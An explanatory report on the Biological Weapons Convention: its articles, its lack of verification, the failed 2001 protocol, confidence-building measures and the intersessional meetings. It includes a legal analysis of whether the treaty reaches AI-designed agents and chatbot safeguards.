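# The Biological Weapons Convention's intersessional process and AI-enabled biological risks

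## What does the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and does the ban reach AI?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a 1972 treaty under which governments renounce biological and toxin weapons. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, drafted it. Governments could sign it from 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, it was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has only 15 articles and provides for no inspectors or scientific body.

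The countries that have joined the treaty, its states parties, review it at a conference roughly every five years. Between these Review Conferences they hold smaller meetings, known as the intersessional process. Since 2023 they have spent most of that process's time in the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, whose last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026. When the Group met in August 2026, its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, pointed to recent reports of AI systems designing viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that such capabilities may outpace governments' ability to understand and govern them, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie. The states parties' options for responding depend first on what they have already promised.

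### What the articles require

Under Article I, a state party promises never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes, other biological agents or toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for the hostile use of such agents. Biodefence programmes remain lawful. Article I does not list "use" among the prohibited acts, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of these weapons in war, and the BWC reaffirms that ban, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains. The omission makes little practical difference, since a state cannot use a weapon it has never made, acquired or kept. Article II obliges a state that holds biological weapons to destroy them or divert them to peaceful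 purposes.

Article III forbids a state to transfer any of the Article I items to "any recipient whatsoever", including private persons, but this ban covers only the listed items. It also forbids a state to assist, encourage or induce "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire them. This second ban covers help of any kind, but names only states and international organisations as the ones helped. Official summaries omit that limit. Both UNODA's page and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…* (2025), a background paper by the treaty's small secretariat, describe the ban as covering assistance to "anyone". The treaty's wording matters a good deal for AI because an AI system provides information, usually to a private person.

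Article IV requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to outlaw biological weapons and to prevent anyone from developing, making, acquiring or keeping them on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The treaty places no direct obligations on companies or individuals, and reaches them only through the criminal laws, licences and export controls that their governments adopt.

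Three further articles concern suspected breaches and their consequences. Article V commits states to consult and cooperate over any problem in applying the treaty. Article VI lets a state ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach, and requires all parties to cooperate if the Council investigates. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and according to the Arms Control Association, the Council has never used its power to investigate. Article VII requires states to assist a party that a violation has exposed to danger.

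Article X, by contrast, gives states the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. Developing and exporting countries have long argued over how far this right limits export controls. Article XII provides for the Review Conferences and requires them to take new scientific and technological developments into account.

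### A ban defined by purpose

Article I bans agents according to the purpose for which a state holds them, not by listing forbidden germs. Arms control specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. A vaccine manufacturer may keep a lethal pathogen in the amounts its work requires, but a state that keeps the same pathogen in order to spread disease is in breach. Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025) point out in *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, that intent is therefore part of the definition. They conclude that the treaty does not cover a natural epidemic, or the accidental escape of a pathogen from a laboratory that was not developing it as a weapon.

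The idea is about forty years older than the BWC. In *Trust & Verify* (2025), the bulletin of the London verification charity VERTIC, Jean Pascal Zanders, a researcher on chemical and biological disarmament, traces it to the League of Nations committees that prepared the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 to 1934. Those committees had to distinguish the use of toxic chemicals in war from their use in commerce. They rejected a list of chemicals because nobody could keep it up to date with such fast-moving science. They also rejected thresholds of toxicity or lethality, and definitions by chemical structure, since chemists would probably soon discover compounds that no such definition anticipated. They decided to ban the purpose rather than the substance, and a British draft convention of April 1933 contains the first version of the rule. The committees were discussing chemicals, and their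 members did not negotiate the BWC, but the same reasoning applies to organisms, which also change without human help.

A purpose test is hard to apply because someone has to establish the purpose, and a laboratory working on a vaccine can look much like one working on a weapon. The words "types" and "quantities" in Article I help a little, because a stock of pathogen far too large for any medical programme is itself evidence that the purpose is not peaceful. A computer file has no comparable quantity, so its purpose can't be inferred this way.

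The states parties have confirmed several times that the ban covers new scientific developments. At the Seventh Review Conference, in 2011, they declared that Article I covers every relevant advance "in the life sciences and in other fields of science". The secretariat's compilation of earlier agreements for the Ninth Review Conference, in 2022, describes the ban as covering agents and toxins "naturally or artificially created or altered, as well as their components". Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026) rely on both texts in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*. The phrase "other fields of science" is broad enough to include computer science, but neither statement makes a program or a data file a prohibited item, which makes the ban difficult to apply to AI.

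### Three cases

If a government laboratory used an AI model to design an agent for use against an enemy, Article I would still apply, because it covers agents whatever their origin or method of production. The article bans development as well as production, and on an ordinary reading development includes design, so the state would be in breach before anyone made the agent.

Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, is less confident about the early stages. He is a scholar of technology and defence policy at the US National Defense University, not a treaty lawyer. He accepts that the treaty condemns malicious products and outcomes, but argues that its language does not address the earlier work that enables them, and he asks at what point a general-purpose technique stops being peaceful research and becomes the building of weapons capacity. This question poses little difficulty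 when a laboratory's hostile purpose is known. In practice, though, the laboratory would describe its work as defensive, and other states could only consult under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. If a university or contractor did the modelling, the state would have duties under Article IV as well, and if the state gave the result to an ally's weapons programme, it would breach Article III.

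It is less clear whether the ban covers a file that contains a designed genome, because Article I names agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, but not information or software.

Alexanian and colleagues make the best developed argument for a broad reading, writing about synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA and RNA manufactured from digital sequence data. They begin with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to read a treaty's terms in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The purpose stated in the BWC's preamble is to "exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents being used as weapons, and they argue that an exception for synthetic agents would defeat it. They also invoke the principle of evolutionary interpretation, under which the meaning of general terms evolves as technology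 changes. Finally, they cite the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the law on the use of force and humanitarian law apply to all weapons, whatever the technology.

This argument is persuasive for molecules, because DNA is a physical material and the agreed language on "components" clearly covers it. To cover a file, the argument must also show that a description of an agent is itself an agent, and this does not follow from the law's neutrality about how someone makes an agent. A lawyer who prefers the narrow reading can also point out that the drafters listed information alongside equipment and materials in Article X but did not mention it in Article I.

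The ban can still apply to a genome design file because of what a state does with it. A state that commissions and keeps a design in order to build a weapon is developing the agent the design describes, and the file is part of that development even if it is not itself a forbidden object. Article III's ban on assistance works similarly. A state that sends the design to another state seeking a weapon has assisted it, whatever the legal status of the file.

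The bans leave a gap when the recipient is a private group, because the transfer ban then applies only if the file counts as an Article I item, and the assistance ban does not name private recipients. Article IV still applies, as does UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires all states to adopt domestic controls to keep non-state actors from acquiring biological weapons. Past Review Conferences have also called for effective national export controls to carry out Article III. Giordano doubts that this is enough. Sequence data, laboratory protocols and scripts for automated equipment now cross borders as digital files, and he notes that the shared control lists of the Australia Group, an association of exporting countries, are voluntary and apply only to its members. A government that tightens its controls must also consider Article X, because the treaty protects the exchange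 of the same kind of file with a vaccine developer.

The third test is a private company's general chatbot that gives a useful answer to a dangerous question. Article I hardly applies, because no state has developed or acquired anything, and the company built the chatbot for ordinary purposes, which makes it probably legal under the general purpose criterion. Article III does not apply either, because the state has not transferred a listed item or assisted another state. The answer would change if a government ran the chatbot to help a foreign weapons programme, because that would be state assistance.

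Article IV is therefore the most relevant provision. It requires governments to prohibit users from making biological weapons. It also requires them to *prevent* this, and how much prevention it demands depends on the meaning of "necessary". Alexanian and colleagues argue that states are obliged to adopt effective control measures and should therefore have DNA suppliers screen both the sequences that customers order and the customers themselves. The same argument could make safeguards on AI models a necessary measure, but the analogy is imperfect. A DNA supplier ships material that can become part of a weapon, whereas a chatbot supplies words, some of which the user could find elsewhere. The case for safeguards would depend largely on how much the system adds to what that user can do. The treaty sets no standard for deciding this, so one government could reasonably conclude that its criminal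 law suffices, and another that developers must test and restrict their models. If the company and the user are in different countries, each government is responsible only for what lies within its own jurisdiction or control.

Specialists differ on how well the treaty's text covers new technology. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), written for a Nuclear Threat Initiative biosecurity competition, argues that technology, including AI-enabled biotechnology, is outpacing the treaty's definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". Giordano would leave the general prohibition alone and add a "living" annex that states would revise on a fixed schedule. The annex would contain a shared vocabulary for new techniques and agreed signs of suspicious activity. Alexanian and colleagues think the existing text is sufficient for synthetic DNA, and want the states parties to recognise expressly that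 screening is consistent with their obligations.

The last approach is the most persuasive on Article I. The gap in the treaty is fairly narrow. It concerns information that reaches private persons, where the treaty leaves each government to decide what is necessary. A new definition that named particular technologies would do little to close this gap, and a state could claim that whatever the text left out was allowed, a problem with lists that the League's committees foresaw. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of states parties have accepted it, and it binds only those that have. Giordano's annex avoids some of these objections, though states would still have to agree on its contents.

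### Who can settle the question

The treaty creates no tribunal or agency that could rule on whether it covers an AI model or a genome file. The states parties therefore interpret the treaty themselves, and at their Review Conferences they have agreed on additional understandings of what its articles mean.

UNODA counts 189 states parties and four signatories that have not ratified. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives 190 parties, but UNODA's figure matches the accessions recorded in CBW Events (2025), which lists Comoros as the 188th party, in February 2025, and Kiribati as the 189th, in May. Egypt, Somalia and Syria are among the four signatories. Israel has neither signed nor ratified. For negotiations, the parties divide into a Western Group, an Eastern European Group and a large Group of the Non-Aligned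 Movement and Other States. Russia left the Eastern European Group at the 2022 Review Conference and announced a "Group of One", according to UNODA's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States*.

The BWC has no international organisation of its own, and negotiations on a verification protocol that might have created one collapsed in 2001. It instead has an Implementation Support Unit (ISU), which the Sixth Review Conference set up in 2006 within UNODA's Geneva branch. The ISU services meetings, handles states' yearly declarations about their laboratories and related matters, encourages more countries to join, and runs a database of offers and requests for assistance. It has no mandate to investigate anyone. The 2022 Review Conference increased its staff from three to four. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five ISU officials and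 an intern as the meeting's secretariat. CBW Events singled out an intern for keeping the Working Group's draft report up to date on screen that same month as delegations amended it.

The states parties provide all of the ISU's funding, but they don't always pay on time. In 2018 they created a Working Capital Fund to cover shortfalls from late payments, which CBW Events says has eased the problem but not solved it. UNODA reports that the European Union has added more than 14 million euros in voluntary support since 2006, mostly for training and other capacity-building in developing countries. By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons, proposed a regular budget of 87.6 million euros for 2025 alone (OPCW, 2024).

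The states parties make decisions by consensus, which means that a text passes when no state party objects. According to CBW Events, few delegations usually get all they want, but each can accept a result in which the gains outweigh the losses. Consensus is a practice that the treaty's articles do not require, although the Working Group's mandate, set by the 2022 Review Conference, requires the Group to adopt its report by consensus. States also disagree about which meetings can make decisions. CBW Events reported from the Working Group in 2025 that some states insist only a Review Conference can do so, while others hold that it can delegate its powers. On the stricter view, an agreed statement on AI would have to wait for the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027.

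Delegations negotiate such texts paragraph by paragraph. They agree to each paragraph *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole text, and if they don't, no delegation remains committed to any paragraph. At the August 2026 session, some delegations declined in the formal meeting to confirm paragraphs that had been agreed in informal talks. The chair also set aside the question of what role consensus should play in any new bodies the Group might recommend, judging it too divisive for the moment.

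A single objection can stop even routine business. The annual Meeting of States Parties in December 2025 drew 119 delegations and was scheduled for three days, but it could not reach consensus on its programme of work or its rules of procedure. CBW Events reported that about a dozen delegations took the floor and none explicitly supported the Russian position. The meeting ended on the first day, after delegations submitted their general debate speeches in writing and adopted a report at 5:30 p.m.

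## Why does the treaty have no system for checking compliance?

The diplomats who drafted the BWC included no routine verification, meaning no regular way to gather and judge evidence on whether a state keeps its obligations. Between 1991 and 2001 the states parties made the one serious attempt to add it and give the treaty inspectors. They commissioned a technical study, then negotiated a legally binding protocol. The text was nearly complete when the United States rejected it, so a single government ended this effort too.

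### The experts' study

The Third Review Conference, in September 1991, asked government experts to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", leaving the political decision for later. The group, known as VEREX, held four sessions in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth. It looked for measures that could show whether a state was making or keeping biological agents without a peaceful justification, or making or keeping weapons to deliver them. Its criteria included cost, the effect on research and trade secrets, and how well each measure distinguished prohibited from permitted work.

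The experts identified 21 measures, set out in VEREX's *Report* (1993). Some can be carried out from a distance, such as government declarations, surveys of scientific publications, data on transfers, and satellite images. Others require people on site to interview staff, inspect equipment, audit records or take samples. The experts agreed that no single measure could establish whether a state was in breach. They also examined five combinations, including declarations backed by information sharing and visual inspection, and found that combining measures could improve the information but also compound their weaknesses. Overall, they concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty. Both sides in the later dispute could cite these findings in support of their positions.

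The group also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility and one by the United Kingdom at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three governments said the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. The evidence was useful but limited, because the trials took place at cooperative sites and did not test whether inspectors could find a hidden weapons programme.

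Around the same time, Britain, Russia and the United States made their own arrangement for visits to biological sites. While VEREX was still at work, the US congressional audit office (GAO) suggested in its report *Arms Control* that these visits and VEREX's study might show how to overcome the obstacles to verification. It also judged that the treaty might need some form of verification to be effective.

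### The draft protocol

The states parties took up the VEREX report at a special conference in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for strengthening the treaty. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, allowed for "possible verification measures" in a legally binding instrument. The measures were to cover all relevant facilities and activities, and to be reliable, cost-effective and as unintrusive as possible. These aims conflict, because a system that covers every relevant laboratory is unlikely to be cheap or unintrusive.

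According to SIPRI's *Chemical and Biological Arms Control*, the Group met 24 times between January 1995 and August 2001. Tóth again chaired it. In an early draft, included in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997), most of the text is in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed on. The bracketed text includes the word "verification" before "protocol". By 2001 the working text had grown to 343 pages. Tóth then replaced it with a 210-page compromise known as the composite text, which the UN library lists as the United Nations' *Protocol to the Convention* (2001).

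Under the composite text, states would have had to declare their biodefence programmes and the facilities most relevant to the treaty. A new international organisation would have analysed the declarations and visited a random selection of the declared sites. If a declaration raised doubts, the organisation could have pursued them by letter, then in a consultative meeting, then with a visit. A state that suspected a breach could have asked for an investigation of a particular facility, or a field investigation in an area where an agent appeared to have been released.

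In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), three British academics who had followed the talks closely, expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of facilities. They also expected investigations to be extremely rare because any request for one would be highly political.

### The US rejection

The Group's final session opened on 23 July 2001, and in the first two days over 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed the composite text as the basis for a final agreement. This support may have been weaker than it appeared. The Acronym Institute, which covered the session, reported that some diplomats suspected others of endorsing the text to win easy credit before an expected American refusal.

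The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, the US negotiator, Mahley (2001), said that the draft would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He said that no redrafting could solve these problems, because the draft relied on a model borrowed from other kinds of weapons that did not suit biology.

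Mahley also objected to what other governments wanted in return. Some wanted the parties to dissolve their separate export control arrangements once the protocol was in force, and one delegation that week had called for removing references to commercial secrets. Others wanted to define the treaty's terms, which he feared would narrow the ban. He also said that parts of the text conflicted with conditions for ratification by the US Senate. Export controls were central to the old dispute over Article X, so the talks might have stalled even without the American announcement.

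Pearson and colleagues answered the statement point by point. They recalled that the United States had itself proposed a mandatory, legally binding regime with short-notice on-site measures in 1994. In July 1998 it had joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits, investigations and a small permanent organisation. They counted only 16 American working papers among more than 450, and saw little in them to suggest that the United States opposed the whole approach. They said US negotiators had often asked for weaker versions of the measures that Mahley now dismissed as ineffective.

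This record shows that American policy had changed, but not that Mahley was wrong about what inspectors could find. The same three academics argued more convincingly that he had failed to compare the protocol with the existing treaty, which offered almost no means of checking compliance.

*BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the other participants decided not to conclude a protocol without the United States. A practical reason was that the United States had, in Mahley's words, the most extensive biodefence programme that any participant had described. On 17 August the Group failed to agree even on a procedural report. CBW Events notes that the Group could have continued its work, as several delegates wished, if it had not needed consensus.

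### Why biology is hard to inspect

The first technical difficulty is that the equipment is dual use. Vaccine and weapons programmes can grow, process and store microbes with much the same machinery. Mahley said that almost any facility doing biological work of any size could, under some conditions, turn to weapons work. The ban depends on purpose, but finding the machinery only shows an inspector what the site could do. The VEREX experts likewise thought that some of their measures could not, by themselves, distinguish permitted from prohibited activity.

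Measuring quantities is less useful in biological inspections than in chemical ones. An inspector at a chemical plant can compare the raw material that came in with the product that went out, and a large shortfall is a reason for suspicion. Microbes multiply, so a laboratory can grow a large amount from a small one, and an inspector who checks its freezer learns little about how much it could hold later. For the same reason, a missing sample may matter even if it is too small to notice.

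A state does not need a stockpile of biological weapons. It can maintain the staff and equipment to make a weapon, use them for ordinary work, and postpone production until it wants the weapon. Until then, there may be no excess stock to find. An unusually large stock would still point to a breach, but its absence is little evidence that the state is complying.

Inspectors could learn more from records, samples and conversations with staff, but companies have reasons to restrict this access. Mahley pointed out that a plant's overall capacity can reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and its equipment layout can reveal how it achieves its efficiency. A company that used the protocol's safeguards to hide such details might appear to be hiding a weapon. Pearson and colleagues noted that the draft declarations required no proprietary information. The trial inspections of the early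 1990s also suggest that governments can manage this problem, but three governments' reports on their own trials are not enough to settle the question.

Biodefence is the hardest activity to check. People who develop vaccines, detectors and protective equipment have to handle the agents an enemy might use, and may study how those agents cause harm or spread. From outside, this can look like preparation for an attack. Governments also keep some of the work secret because it could reveal gaps in their defences. Mahley argued that declarations covering all biodefence would expose too much, while narrower ones would let a cheating state move its work to sites it did not have to declare.

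*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an editorial in a specialist journal on chemical and biological weapons, disagreed. It argued that other states would generally be reassured if a government routinely declared the location and general nature of its defensive work, but suspicious if the same information first appeared in a press leak. This is persuasive for basic facts about a programme, but such declarations do not help inspectors judge the secret research inside it.

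### What the chemical treaty can and cannot teach

Negotiators often took the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as their model. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it bans weapons by purpose. Its three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what states must report and what inspectors may check, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. States declare relevant plants and the quantities of scheduled chemicals they make or use above set thresholds. Inspectors from the treaty's organisation, the OPCW, check these declarations on site. They also oversaw the destruction of declared stockpiles.

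According to Mahley, this works because making the immediate precursors of chemical weapons is economical only at a limited number of plants. The chemicals are toxic and corrosive, so these plants need recognisable infrastructure, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. By contrast, he estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of facilities relevant to the BWC, and their number and locations changed often. He saw no hope of a complete and current inventory, and said that nobody in the Ad Hoc Group would contemplate an organisation large enough to visit them all regularly.

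A biological treaty could still use lists of agents to set what states must report, as long as the lists did not define what the treaty bans. The VEREX experts thought many of their measures would require agreed lists, but found such lists difficult to draw up. Quantity thresholds are even less useful, because a small culture can grow into a large one.

A permanent inspectorate, rules to protect secrets during visits, and investigations at a state's request transfer more easily from the chemical treaty to biology. The draft protocol adapted them by asking for far fewer declarations than the chemical treaty does. It also added procedures for obtaining overdue declarations and clarifying doubtful ones, which Pearson and colleagues regarded as improvements on the chemical model. Inspectors would have had to judge whether a site's staff, equipment and records fitted its stated purpose, because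 they could not have accounted for quantities of material as they do for chemicals. Such judgements are easier to dispute than measured quantities.

### What states use instead

Without a protocol, states rely on older and weaker procedures. The table follows a comparison that Pearson and colleagues made in 2001.

| Task | Draft protocol | Treaty alone |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting | Mandatory declarations, with measures to obtain missing ones | Confidence-building measures |
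| Checking the reports | Analysis and randomly selected visits | None |
| Resolving doubts about a report | Correspondence, a meeting, then a visit | None |
| Raising a suspected breach | Consultations that can lead to an investigation | Article V consultations or an Article VI complaint |
| Investigating an alleged attack | Field investigation | UN Secretary-General's investigation, if the state concerned invites it |
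| Investigating a suspect site | Facility investigation | None |

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are the yearly reports that states send to the ISU. The Second Review Conference created them in 1986 to reduce doubts and suspicions, and the Third expanded them in 1991. The forms now cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, publication of research, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Their content has changed little since 1991, although states made minor revisions in 2011.

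Participation has improved. States submitted 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The 2024 total means about three in five parties took part. In August 2025, the ISU's chief told the Working Group that 102 reports had arrived so far that year, 14 more than at the same point in 2024, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025). The chief also said that the number of parties that had never submitted a report had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35.

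Few people appear to read the reports. About 65 per cent of the 2025 submissions were open only to other states parties. At a workshop for officials who handle treaty matters for their governments, the ISU asked whether they read other countries' reports. Of the 60 or so who responded, only 7 per cent did so regularly and 29 per cent never did. The sample was small and not fully representative, but these are the people one would most expect to read the reports. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also lists a lack of analysis among the system's weaknesses, along with doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate. The ISU's chief reminded delegations that CBMs are not a substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance.

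States have occasionally used the treaty's procedures for suspected breaches. In September 2022, Russia called a formal consultative meeting under Article V over its claims that the United States was helping Ukraine to develop biological weapons. The US State Department's account, published in HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia's Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022), describes detailed presentations by American and Ukrainian experts to delegations from 89 countries. According to this account, more than 35 of the 42 countries that spoke noted the importance of the kind of peaceful cooperation the two governments described. This is one side's summary, and countries could support such cooperation without ruling on the accusation. The participating states reached no agreed finding, and Article V provides no inspectors who could have established the facts.

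Russia then took its complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Its draft resolution, which would have set up an investigation, failed on 2 November 2022. Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, but even nine would not have been enough because three permanent members opposed it.

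The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism is a way to investigate alleged attacks without going through the Security Council. It dates from the 1980s, covers chemical, biological and toxin weapons, and operates outside the BWC. It has no standing inspectorate, so the Secretary-General draws on experts and laboratories nominated by member states when needed. UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) reports a roster of 649 qualified experts. The mission to Syria in 2013 showed that investigators can collect useful evidence even in wartime, but it concerned chemical weapons. The Mechanism covers only alleged use, so investigators cannot use it to examine a laboratory that a government suspects of preparing for an attack.

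### Would partial verification deter anyone?

Mahley opposed the protocol partly because he thought its inspections were unlikely to catch a state with a secret programme. States would declare what he called an almost random selection of the relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would take place in countries unlikely to seek biological weapons, because most of the world's biological industry is there. He also argued that innocent companies would bear the costs and might face false accusations.

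The journal editors argued that the protocol's declarations, visits and investigations would together make a government less confident that it could keep a programme hidden. A government hiding a programme would have to keep its paperwork, staff and sites consistent with a cover story for years. Supporters of the protocol did not expect routine visits to catch a violator in the act. Former US ambassador James Leonard told a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its clear imperfections (recorded with the testimony of Mahley, 2001, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

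Mahley's argument is strong against random visits, but it does not defeat the case for investigations, which need no complete inventory of laboratories. A government with intelligence about a particular site needs a way to get inspectors inside. The editors cited three Russian military facilities, at Ekaterinburg, Kirov and Sergiyev Posad, that had done offensive work under the Soviet Union. The United States knew where they were but still had questions about them, and the editors asked how it would resolve those questions without a protocol. Mahley himself thought it important that investigators be able to examine disease outbreaks, and criticised other delegations for trying to restrict this. A state could undermine an investigation by removing evidence before inspectors arrived or by refusing them entry, though other governments would learn something from a refusal.

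Neither side can show how much deterrence the protocol would have produced, because no state has ever been subject to such a system. The journal editors therefore recommended joint trials at biodefence and industrial sites, eventually including practice investigations. Twenty-four years later, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London made a similar recommendation in *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025), which calls for states to practise consultation and to rehearse verification techniques in the field. She cites a study by VERTIC and King's College London which found that microbial forensics, remote sensing and analysis of public information could strengthen monitoring. The study also concluded, as VEREX had in 1993, that no single measure can ensure compliance.

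Voluntary trials would be a sensible way to find out what inspectors can detect, but states parties disagree even about these. CBW Events reports that some see voluntary transparency exercises as a distraction from negotiating formal verification, while others see them as a way to test ideas for it. States also disagree about the legal form of any future system. CBW Events reported that in August 2026, less than a year after proposing to use AI to help verify the treaty, the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the Working Group's draft text on verification.

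## How do the meetings between review conferences work?

The intersessional process began as a substitute for the negotiations that collapsed in 2001. The Fifth Review Conference opened that November and suspended its work without agreeing on a final declaration. When it resumed a year later, it agreed only on a modest programme of annual meetings on fixed topics, to run until the next Review Conference. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) identifies this as the first intersessional programme. The states parties have agreed on four more since.

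### Four rounds of discussion

The first four programmes all combined meetings of experts with an annual Meeting of States Parties.

| Years | Days a year | Format | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05 | 15 | Two weeks of experts, one week of states parties | National laws and security of pathogens (2003); responses to alleged attacks, and disease surveillance (2004); codes of conduct for scientists (2005) |
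| 2007–10 | 10 | One week of each | National implementation and regional cooperation (2007); laboratory safety and security, research oversight and codes of conduct (2008); help with detecting and containing disease (2009); assistance after an alleged attack (2010) |
| 2012–15 | 10 | One week of each | Every year: cooperation and assistance, science and technology, national implementation. In addition: confidence-building measures (2012–13) and Article VII assistance (2014–15) |
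| 2018–20 | 12 | Five Meetings of Experts over eight days, then four days of states parties | One meeting each on cooperation, science and technology, national implementation, assistance and preparedness, and strengthening the treaty's institutions |

The purpose of the meetings hardly changed from one programme to the next. They were to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on the listed topics, and none could adopt new measures for the treaty. The decision behind the 2007–10 programme, which the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Draft Report of the Meeting of Experts* (2007) reproduces, was typical. It required the meetings to reach any conclusions by consensus and the next Review Conference to consider the results and decide what to do about them. From 2018 the annual Meeting of States Parties could also settle the programme's own budget and finances, and that December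 it used this power to create the Working Capital Fund.

Each year, officials and specialists exchanged information in the summer, and the states parties met in December to agree on what they had learned. According to the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report the Meeting of Experts* (2012), delegations from 83 states parties spent five days in Geneva in July 2012 and made 45 presentations or statements on that year's four topics. Six outside organisations and experts joined the informal exchanges as guests. The chairman then compiled the delegations' proposals in a long table, with each country's name beside its words. The meeting noted that his paper "had no status", and the expert meetings of 2007 and 2019 attached the same disclaimer to their chairs' papers.

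The December meetings agreed on texts, but the wording was cautious. The *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2013) records governments' agreement that some of the advances in biology they had reviewed could be used for hostile purposes. They noted "the value of" proportionate oversight, shared information and continued discussion of dual-use research, but the passage assigned no tasks and set no deadlines.

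Science became a standing agenda item only in 2012. Before then, it was on the agenda only in some years, under narrower headings such as codes of conduct. The standing item let delegations review new developments every year, but they had to split ten days among four topics and had no expert body to prepare an assessment for them.

The next programme started late because the Eighth Review Conference, in 2016, could not agree on one and left the task to the Meeting of States Parties in December 2017. That meeting adopted a programme that gave science its own two-day Meeting of Experts each year, with genome editing as the special subject for 2018. Ninety-six delegations attended the 2019 meeting. The chair's summary, annexed to the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019), reported broad support for a systematic scientific review process under the treaty. Views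 also seemed to converge on many of its features, including a wide range of expertise, geographical diversity and protection from political influence. According to the summary, states had been discussing the subject and submitting papers on it since 2011.

### What the discussions led to

A few concrete measures date from these years, including the ISU, the revised forms for confidence-building measures, and the database of offers and requests for help under Article X, which the Seventh Review Conference set up in 2011. According to CBW Events, some delegations have since described the database as underused.

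Some of the meetings' benefits are harder to measure. CBW Events reports that diplomats and scientists often failed to understand each other at first and took some time to develop common working practices. The meetings also kept governments talking about the treaty after 2001, when they might have stopped. It would be unfair to criticise the meetings for failing to produce new obligations, since they were mandated only to hold discussions.

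The process was weak at turning discussion into action. The states parties discussed codes of conduct for scientists in 2005, in 2008, and again from 2018. In October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still proposed only to encourage states to promote voluntary codes. Scientific review followed a similar course. By 2019 there was wide agreement at the experts' meeting on what a review process should look like, but only a Review Conference could create one. In the final week of the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, negotiators removed more and more detail from successive drafts to reach consensus. The conference decided to develop a review mechanism but left its design for later.

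States could therefore spend several years of a programme building agreement on a subject, and a single government could undo the result in the last days of a Review Conference. Guthrie, of CBW Events, says that Iran considerably weakened the outcomes of the 2016 and 2022 conferences by blocking consensus. This is one observer's judgement, though he has reported on every BWC meeting open to non-governmental organisations since 2006.

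One remedy would be to let the annual meetings make more decisions. During the August 2025 session, someone asked why the same states, often sitting in the same room, could be trusted to decide correctly only once every five years. Precedent supports this view, because the 2016 Review Conference delegated a decision to the 2017 annual meeting, which made it. Governments that oppose the idea can reply that each programme's mandate expressly reserved further action for the next Review Conference. The precedent shows only that a Review Conference can delegate a decision, not that annual meetings have a general power to decide.

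### The Working Group's mandate

The Ninth Review Conference replaced the separate expert meetings with a single Working Group open to all states parties. Its president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, later said that the main achievement was to break "a 21-year-old deadlock" and return verification to the agenda, as CBW Events reports. The earlier meetings had to promote common understanding. The Working Group has to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and make recommendations to the states parties. The conference gave it seven topics:

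- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments relevant to the treaty
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

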